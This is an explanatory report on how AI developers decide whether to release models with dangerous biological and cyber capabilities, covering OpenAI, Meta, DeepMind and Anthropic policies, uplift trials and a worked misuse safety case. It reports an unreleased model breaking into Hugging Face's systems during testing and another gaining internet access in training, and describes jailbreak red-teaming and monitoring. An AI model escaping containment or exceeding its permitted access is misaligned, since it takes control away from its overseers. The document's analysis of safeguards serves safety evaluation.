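A rival's release does not move OpenAI's High biology threshold, which has a fixed baseline, but it may change the safeguards that OpenAI requires. Another developer might release a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that if it can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own requirements in that area, under three conditions:

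1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the clause is that once attackers have an unprotected alternative, strict safeguards may achieve little but still inconvenience legitimate users. One objection is that the clause invites a race to the bottom. A company that loses customers to a less careful rival has a commercial reason to conclude that its own safeguards no longer help. If it relaxes them, other companies can give the same reason for relaxing theirs. OpenAI itself uses the phrase "race to the bottom" and offers the third condition as its answer. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, repeats that OpenAI's safeguards would remain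 more protective than the other developer's.

That answer sets a minimum, but the least careful developer determines how high it is. If every company had the same clause, all their safeguards could end up only slightly stronger than the weakest company's without anyone breaking a rule.

A small calculation shows how much then depends on the first condition. As in the earlier illustration, suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt misuse and that an unsafeguarded model raises each person's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. Half can get past the rival's safeguards, and 5% can get past OpenAI's. OpenAI now relaxes its safeguards until 40% can get past them, which still leaves them more protective than the rival's.

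If everyone who can defeat OpenAI's safeguards can also defeat the rival's, the two models together add 2 successes a year both before and after the change. If a person's ability to defeat one is independent of their ability to defeat the other, the share who get past at least one rises from 52.5% to 70%, and the added successes rise by a third, from 2.1 to 2.8 a year. OpenAI would meet the third condition in both cases. To apply the first, it would need to know how far the two groups overlap, which it cannot learn from testing only its own model.

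OpenAI also doesn't make clear when the clause applies. The SAG already considers other companies' models in its ordinary review of residual risk. OpenAI must announce a change when it adjusts the level of safeguards it requires, but the framework gives no test for distinguishing such an adjustment from an ordinary judgement that the residual risk is acceptable.

Common rules would reduce the pressure that makes such a clause attractive. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards when their models were about to exceed a defined capability limit. More cautious developers would then not be at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model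 predicts text, and on other tests, but they did not say who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

### How Meta and Google DeepMind decide

According to METR, company safety policies commonly include full elicitation of model capabilities and conditions for halting development. They differ more in what they require before a release.

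Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Its criteria for choosing risks closely resemble OpenAI's, and OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework as an influence. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and writes threat scenarios that could lead to them. Before applying mitigations, it rates a model "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" by how much the model could contribute to any scenario. A "high" model could contribute substantially to a scenario if released. A "critical" model could do so during development, or could uniquely enable a scenario in a way Meta cannot mitigate in the planned form of release.

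Meta releases a model rated above moderate only if validated mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta defines that level as one at which the model could not contribute substantially to any of the scenarios. This target is more definite than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", though "substantially" still requires judgement.

Meta assumes different adversaries depending on how it releases a model. For a hosted model, it considers people who send requests and use the best known jailbreaks. For open weights or a fine-tuning service, it adds people who can train the model further, and Meta also trains the model on the dangerous subject to find out how capable it could become. The same model could therefore get a higher cyber rating as a download than as a hosted service. Meta describes the results of such testing as an upper bound, while OpenAI describes its own as a lower bound.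 OpenAI's description is safer because somebody could exceed a supposed upper bound by finding a better technique than the testers used.

Meta publishes some of the figures that OpenAI leaves out. In cybersecurity, it first gives a model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not release it in that form until harder tests are complete. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

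For biology, Meta gives an illustrative criterion based on a refusal test called BioTIER. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under adversarial attack. A model could meet this criterion while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the attacked requests. That is hard to reconcile with reducing the risk to "moderate or lower" unless other safeguards provide much of the reduction, or a single unsafe answer helps an attacker very little. Because Meta published the thresholds, outsiders can question whether they are strict enough.

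At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the initial rating, and either can approve the release. OpenAI at least separates the group that assesses a model from the person who decides whether to release it, though that person can overrule the group.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in place of High and Critical. Before the company makes a model that has reached one of these levels generally available, an internal governance body must find the safety case for that level adequate. This resembles OpenAI's Safeguards Report, except that the governance body's approval is required for release, whereas OpenAI's reviewing body makes a recommendation to the chief executive.

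### The announced rewrite and the staged reviews of November 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* used the milder phrase "looking to evolve". OpenAI's post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited two developments that showed the growing risk. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and in July an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

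The break-in happened before any release, but most of version 2's requirements apply at release. The break-in also shows how hard it is to act on test results as a lower bound on a model's capability. By Constantin's account, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, as Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing the runs need.

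OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the start of December 2026. In Version 2, the company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model but still cited the existing threshold. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. The Frontier Governance Framework is not the rewrite either. When it came out in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

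The fullest public account of the newer practice is a post of 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into three stages, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next:

1. Research: OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments.
2. Internal deployment: employees use it for practical work.
3. External deployment: people and organisations outside the company get access.

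At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. The protections it relies on change as the model advances. During research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses. Isolation has failed at least once since the Hugging Face break-in. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training obtained limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

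Isolation is less useful once employees start working with the model, because they may give it access to the internet, internal messages, company code and other infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's own good behaviour, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data out of the company. Version 2 required such safeguards for internal use only in certain cases, such as large-scale use of a model rated High for cybersecurity.

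The staged reviews thus move the first decision from release to training. The post is less clear about who makes that decision. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. Version 2 has the SAG assess the safeguards for every release the framework covers, so the newer wording makes it unclear whether the group must still see each decision.

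## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: releasing when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Its tests neither showed that Opus 4 could do this nor ruled it out, so the company chose safeguards as though the model could.

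The decision followed from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time of the release, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. A model required them if, compared with the tools available in 2023, it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

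One internal team tested Opus 4 and reported on its capabilities, much as in OpenAI's Capabilities Report, and a second team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. According to Anthropic's system card, they saw the scores of every version tested during training, including those without safety training. They ruled out any need for ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. On the same day as Opus 4, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because it judged that Sonnet 4 did not reach the ASL-3 threshold.

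### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must use the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Unfinished or inconclusive testing therefore can't justify weaker safeguards. The announcement also describes the decision to use ASL-3 for Opus 4 as caution that the policy allows. But under the rule as Anthropic states it, ASL-2 was no longer an option once the company could not place Opus 4 well below the threshold.

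The case for this rule is that unnecessary protections are easier to undo than a dangerous release. If Anthropic applies ASL-3 to a model that doesn't need it, its filters block some legitimate biologists, each request takes more computing, and security rules slow down its staff. These problems end when the company lifts the protections, which it said it might do if further tests cleared Opus 4. If it releases a dangerous model under ASL-2, it cannot take back answers that a would-be attacker already has.

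Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that the extra safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of those safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If, for illustration, the harm prevented would be 1,000 times the cost, any probability above 0.1% is enough. A developer might therefore act on evidence that would not convince a scientist that the capability exists.

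Taken to an extreme, the same reasoning would put every safeguard on every model, because no test can reduce *p* to zero. Anthropic avoids this by asking only whether a model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold, which leaves room for judgement. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need for them. This made a false alarm less disruptive. Without that preparation, uncertainty about Opus 4 might have delayed its release.

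The formula compares two sets of safeguards. It does not show that releasing Opus 4 was safe, since ASL-3 safeguards can fail too.

### What the biology tests found

Most of Anthropic's tests were what it calls rule-out tests, the cheaper kind described earlier, which are informative mainly when a model fails them. A rule-in test is harder to pass, so passing it is evidence of danger, and it usually involves human participants.

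In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic used the internet as the baseline because, as its Frontier Red Team explains, it is the most accessible alternative to a model. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

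The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic reported the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk.

Opus 4's uplift was therefore within the acceptable range, but too close to its limit to be reassuring. With so few participants, each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the internet group had averaged 22%, the uplift would have been about 2.9. The trial could cast doubt on the model's safety, but it could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous, because the upper threshold was out of reach. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative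 criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a difference of 80 percentage points.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 acceptable, 5 a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
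| Knowledge of biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Laboratory knowledge, four sets of questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |

In the two long virology tasks, a model had five attempts to design both genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one task, and Anthropic wrote that the results raised its level of concern. Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both. Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation in that range, but the company still ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, so the published thresholds were not the only basis for its decision.

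Anthropic considered the virology test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on it. It considered the weapons-knowledge scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

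None of these tests required anyone to handle cells or equipment. A written plan does not show whether its author can get the materials, perform the steps or keep going after weeks of failure. Experts whom Anthropic consulted disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters as a barrier, and the company used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test scores. It did not run its own tests for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and relied on outside assessments instead. In June 2025, prompted by the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such evaluations capture the danger from amateurs at all. But few developers had anything better. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift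 trial.

### Protection against misuse

Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work every time, rather than on tricks that extract a single fact. It reasoned that an attacker would need help with a long process over many conversations. It did not try to block commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. It was also less worried about jailbreaks that make the model's answers much worse, because such answers give an attacker little uplift.

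The main defence is a set of misuse classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but resemble prohibited ones. They then used artificial examples of each to train the classifiers, which are language models. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

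Several other measures look for attacks that get past the classifiers:

- Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards. They are more accurate but cannot interrupt an answer.
- A bug bounty pays outside researchers to find and report universal jailbreaks.
- Specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that people share or sell.
- When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to close the gap within days to weeks.

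Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the classifiers, subject to continued monitoring.

Before the launch, the bounty programme and other attacks on the classifiers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it found ways to fix. In a separate test of plainly harmful single-message requests on many topics, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology requests in that test. This shows that they catch direct requests, which is much easier than stopping a skilled attacker with weeks to try.

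### Protection against theft

None of these measures would apply to stolen weights, so a thief could ask the model as many questions as the long process requires. Anthropic notes that its tests of resistance to misuse might be impossible to pass if the weights were public.

In the terms of the earlier illustration, theft raises *b*, the share of would-be misusers who get past the safeguards. Suppose 5% get past the classifiers, and there is a 10% chance a thief takes the weights and spreads them to everyone. The expected share is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%. Perfect classifiers would only lower it to 10%. A thief who kept the weights private would raise this average less, but might be the most dangerous user.

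Anthropic therefore added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. The most unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. A one-terabyte file would take nearly three hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and still too loose to guarantee defenders that time.

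ASL-3 security covers criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and broad, untargeted state hacking. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic argues that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That argument addresses only the thieves' own use of the model, but a state that stole the weights could also leak them or pass them on.

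The treatment of insiders is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights just before the company first had to meet the standard. Two-person approval gives some protection against these employees, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it was enough.

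### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards but left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, while OpenAI, also uncertain, treated its model as having reached the High level. Both approaches lead to stronger safeguards, but when a High rating is given as a precaution, outsiders need the evidence behind it to know whether the model has a dangerous capability or the developer merely failed to rule it out.

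### A trial in a real laboratory

The first large test of whether models like these help novices do the physical work began about a month after the Opus 4 release. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without any language models. The models included Opus 4, and all of them ran without safety classifiers. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

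The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In growing cells alone, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further on average, and a higher share of it completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

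Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access moderately hindered people, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

This result makes it less likely that Opus 4 gave ordinary novices a large advantage, and the precaution may have been a false alarm. That does not make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic could not have known the result in May 2025. In the planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high, but in the laboratory, access to a choice of leading models made no clear difference to whether people finished the core work. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because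 a video shows what good technique looks like.

The trial was also too small for a null result to mean much by itself. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. So few participants succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The results also depend on how people used the models. Anthropic's testers gave Opus 4 specialised tools and refined their prompts after each failure, and most of its improvement on the long virology tasks came from designing sequences. The novices had four hours of general training in using language models. When they asked for help assembling DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that beginners may not know enough to spot. A patient attacker with better tools could get more out of the same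 model, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

If wrong sequences held the novices back, a later model that makes fewer of these errors could remove that obstacle even if users' manual skill stayed the same. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology already make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. People are also becoming more practised at using models. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so even a careful study like this one describes models that developers have since replaced. However, the participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and a real attacker would still face these barriers however good the model's advice becomes.

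### The policy since February 2026

Ruling out dangerous capabilities has also become harder in other areas. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said its confidence depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Later that month, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the RSP, a complete rewrite. Its earlier commitment to keep risk acceptable had applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. As with OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals, the objection is that each company can cite the others as a reason to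 do less.

The new version sets some procedures for such decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the remaining risk from its models and explains why their benefits justify it. If industry-wide risk is high and the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to that risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review. These rules make it easier to see when the company decides to accept more risk, but they don't limit how much it may accept.

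Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1 and CB-2:

- **CB-1, non-novel weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4.
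- **CB-2, novel weapons:** the model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. A well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition in May 2026, and in June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

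For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as the original ASL-3 measures. For CB-2, it promises protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses. This is weaker than the CB-2 standard that Anthropic recommends to the industry and considers necessary for safety. Under that standard, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

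The policy is also less specific than before about how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide this. In its recommendations for the industry, it asks developers for a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not specify what form that argument should take.

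## A safety case for misuse safeguards: the 2025 worked example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that institute staff and several outside researchers wrote the safety case to connect test results with decisions. A developer might know how many hours its safeguards had held out against skilled testers, but not whether that was long enough to justify a release.

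Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK defence standard. It distinguishes inability cases, in which a developer argues that a model cannot do the dangerous thing, from cases that rely on measures against misuse. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example can't make an inability case, because it has already found the capability in tests with the safeguards off.

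### The claim and the adversary

The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. Harm could mean deaths per year or financial damage. The developer has to translate the verbal risk levels in its own policy into a number for T, and Clymer and colleagues do not suggest one. Three claims support the conclusion:

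1. The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. As long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The case therefore leaves out trained specialists, well-funded groups and states. Claim 1 is supposed to justify leaving them out, and the only evidence for it is experts' assessment of the capability tests. If the assistant also helps specialists substantially, the conclusion fails even if the rest of the argument is sound.

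The hypothetical safeguards are typical of a hosted model: refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, reports to the police, a bounty for finding jailbreaks, and daily updates to block newly discovered ones.

### What the red team measures

A red team is a group of people whom the developer pays to get past its safeguards. In this example, they measure how long that takes. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, or harmless stand-ins for them, that represents the route to harm. Each member of the red team then produces a curve showing how many of the requests they got answered after a given amount of work. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unsafeguarded model's.

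The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the team little time to test anything else. In the main test, members keep their accounts but lose time whenever they would have been banned. A second team measures how long a banned user needs to regain access, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team cannot try. The developer combines the results and extrapolates them into a smooth trend.

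Some choices deliberately make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Testers can work through the requests in whatever order is easiest, but a real novice needs the answers in the order the project requires. Other choices correct for unrealistic test conditions. A tester who finds a working jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests in one sitting, before a daily update blocks it. The developer therefore runs the update after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Experts have to confirm that a real novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day.

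### From time to risk

The illustrative formula at the start used a fixed share of people who get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay instead. A novice who spends weeks getting answers has less time for everything else, and many will give up. Their "uplift model" calculates the expected harm per year, R, as follows:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, given how long different novices keep trying. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which has to stay below T. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded one, which appears to be a slip.)

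The red team's result enters through the success curve. If r requests would take a novice r/Q days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
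| f(t) | How long novices keep trying | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Dangerous requests a novice makes per day without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team measurement, adjusted and extrapolated |

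Only E(r) is mainly a measurement. The capability tests constrain p_pre(t) and Q, but experts still have to convert test scores into a probability of real-world success. The laboratory trial in the previous section shows how far test scores and real-world success can differ.

The paper's text gives no values for a or D, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose every novice works for six months. With the unsafeguarded assistant, the chance of success grows by half a percentage point a month and reaches 3%. With no assistant, it reaches 1%. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes half a novice's time, so six months of work bring only three months of progress, or a 1.5% chance. With 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the safeguarded assistant adds 10 × 1,000 × (0.015 − 0.01) = 50 expected deaths a year. Without safeguards, it would add 200.

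The formula can also wrongly make an assistant appear to reduce risk. If evading safeguards took five of the six months, the novice's chance of success would be 0.5%, lower than with no assistant, and the calculation would show the assistant preventing 50 deaths a year. A real novice would go back to search engines and textbooks. The developer should therefore count the added risk in such cases as zero. Otherwise, the negative values for people who are bad at evading safeguards will offset the risk from people who are good at it.

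### One branch of the argument

Safeguards that work on the day of release may fail later, because far more people are then looking for ways around them. The developer therefore keeps its red team working after the release and promises to act before the estimated risk exceeds T, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. One branch of the safety case argues that it will act in time:

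- **Claim:** the risk from novices stays below T while the developer follows its procedures.
- **Supporting claim:** the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
- **Supporting claim:** even if all the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk would take longer than a month to reach T.
- **Evidence:** a simulation in which the risk takes three months to reach T.

In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant behaves as though it had no safeguards. The risk rises gradually because the novices still have months of work left. The three-month delay leaves a margin of two months.

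Both numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, a placeholder for the time a real developer would need to notice and fix a problem. The three months follow from the example settings they gave the simulation. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, although news of a working jailbreak could well attract more people.

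The invented numbers show how much depends on the guess about attempts. Set T at 125 expected deaths a year, which reproduces the three-month delay. If the safeguards fail completely, the added deaths rise steadily from 50 to 200 a year over six months and pass 125 halfway through. Now change only the number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Added deaths per year with safeguards | Time to reach T if safeguards fail | Conclusion |
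|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3 months | Release; a one-month response is fast enough |
| 20 | 100 | About 2 weeks | Below T, but a one-month response is too slow |
| 30 | 150 | Already above T | Do not release |

The model, the safeguards and the red team's results are the same in every row. Doubling the guess about damage would have the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. In the middle row, the developer would pass a simple comparison with T before release but would be unable to keep its promise afterwards.

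The argument also works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Their method is harder to apply when there are many routes to harm, because no manageable set of requests would represent them all. Both difficulties can arise in cybersecurity. The branch would also fail for open weights, because the developer could not restrict access.

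### The institute's principles, and what to have ready before release

In February 2025, three months before the worked example, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a more general procedure. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, documents the evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute doesn't prescribe a method for making that decision, and the uplift model is one option.

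Taken together, the principles and the worked example imply that a developer should have seven documents before it ships a model with a dangerous capability:

1. A statement of requirements, naming the harm, the adversaries, the assumptions and the acceptable level of risk.
2. The results of the capability tests with the safeguards off.
3. A safeguards plan. The institute's categories are system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful answers, access safeguards, which keep adversaries out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective.
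4. Evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, including evidence that third parties gathered or checked.
5. The risk estimate, with the source of each input and the effect of changing it.
6. A plan for reassessment and response, saying how often the developer will retest, who can restrict access and how quickly.
7. The argument that connects all of this to the decision, with any criticism from outside reviewers.

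OpenAI's Safeguards Report would contain several of these. The institute's principles do not cover theft of the weights, so the developer needs a separate assessment of its security. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Oxford research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate safeguards report for each major form of deployment, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Those deciding whether to release a model would then have at least one measure of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

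### Red teams and real attackers

Some of the people who attack a released model will be more skilled than anyone the developer hired, and they will have longer to try.

Clymer and colleagues reply that testers only have to be more competent on average than individual novices, with at least the same resources, and don't have to be the world's best attackers. The developer hires them for their track record, pays them large bonuses for success, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer a quick release. Testers may use whatever a novice could find or buy, including other people's jailbreaks.

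This reply is only partly convincing, because a novice who copies an expert's jailbreak needs no skill. The safeguards have to withstand the best attacker who is willing to share, so the case depends heavily on what happens after release: the bounty, the search for published jailbreaks, and the simulation's assumption that the safeguards fail completely. These measures work best against jailbreaks that people post or sell openly. A group that keeps a jailbreak to itself might use up the two-month margin before the developer notices.

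Test results also vary greatly between models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among leading models, and they caution that finding no failure does not guarantee security. A developer whose red team finds nothing has learned roughly the minimum effort an attack takes, but still has to extrapolate beyond that level of effort to obtain E(r).

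### Unknown numbers of attackers

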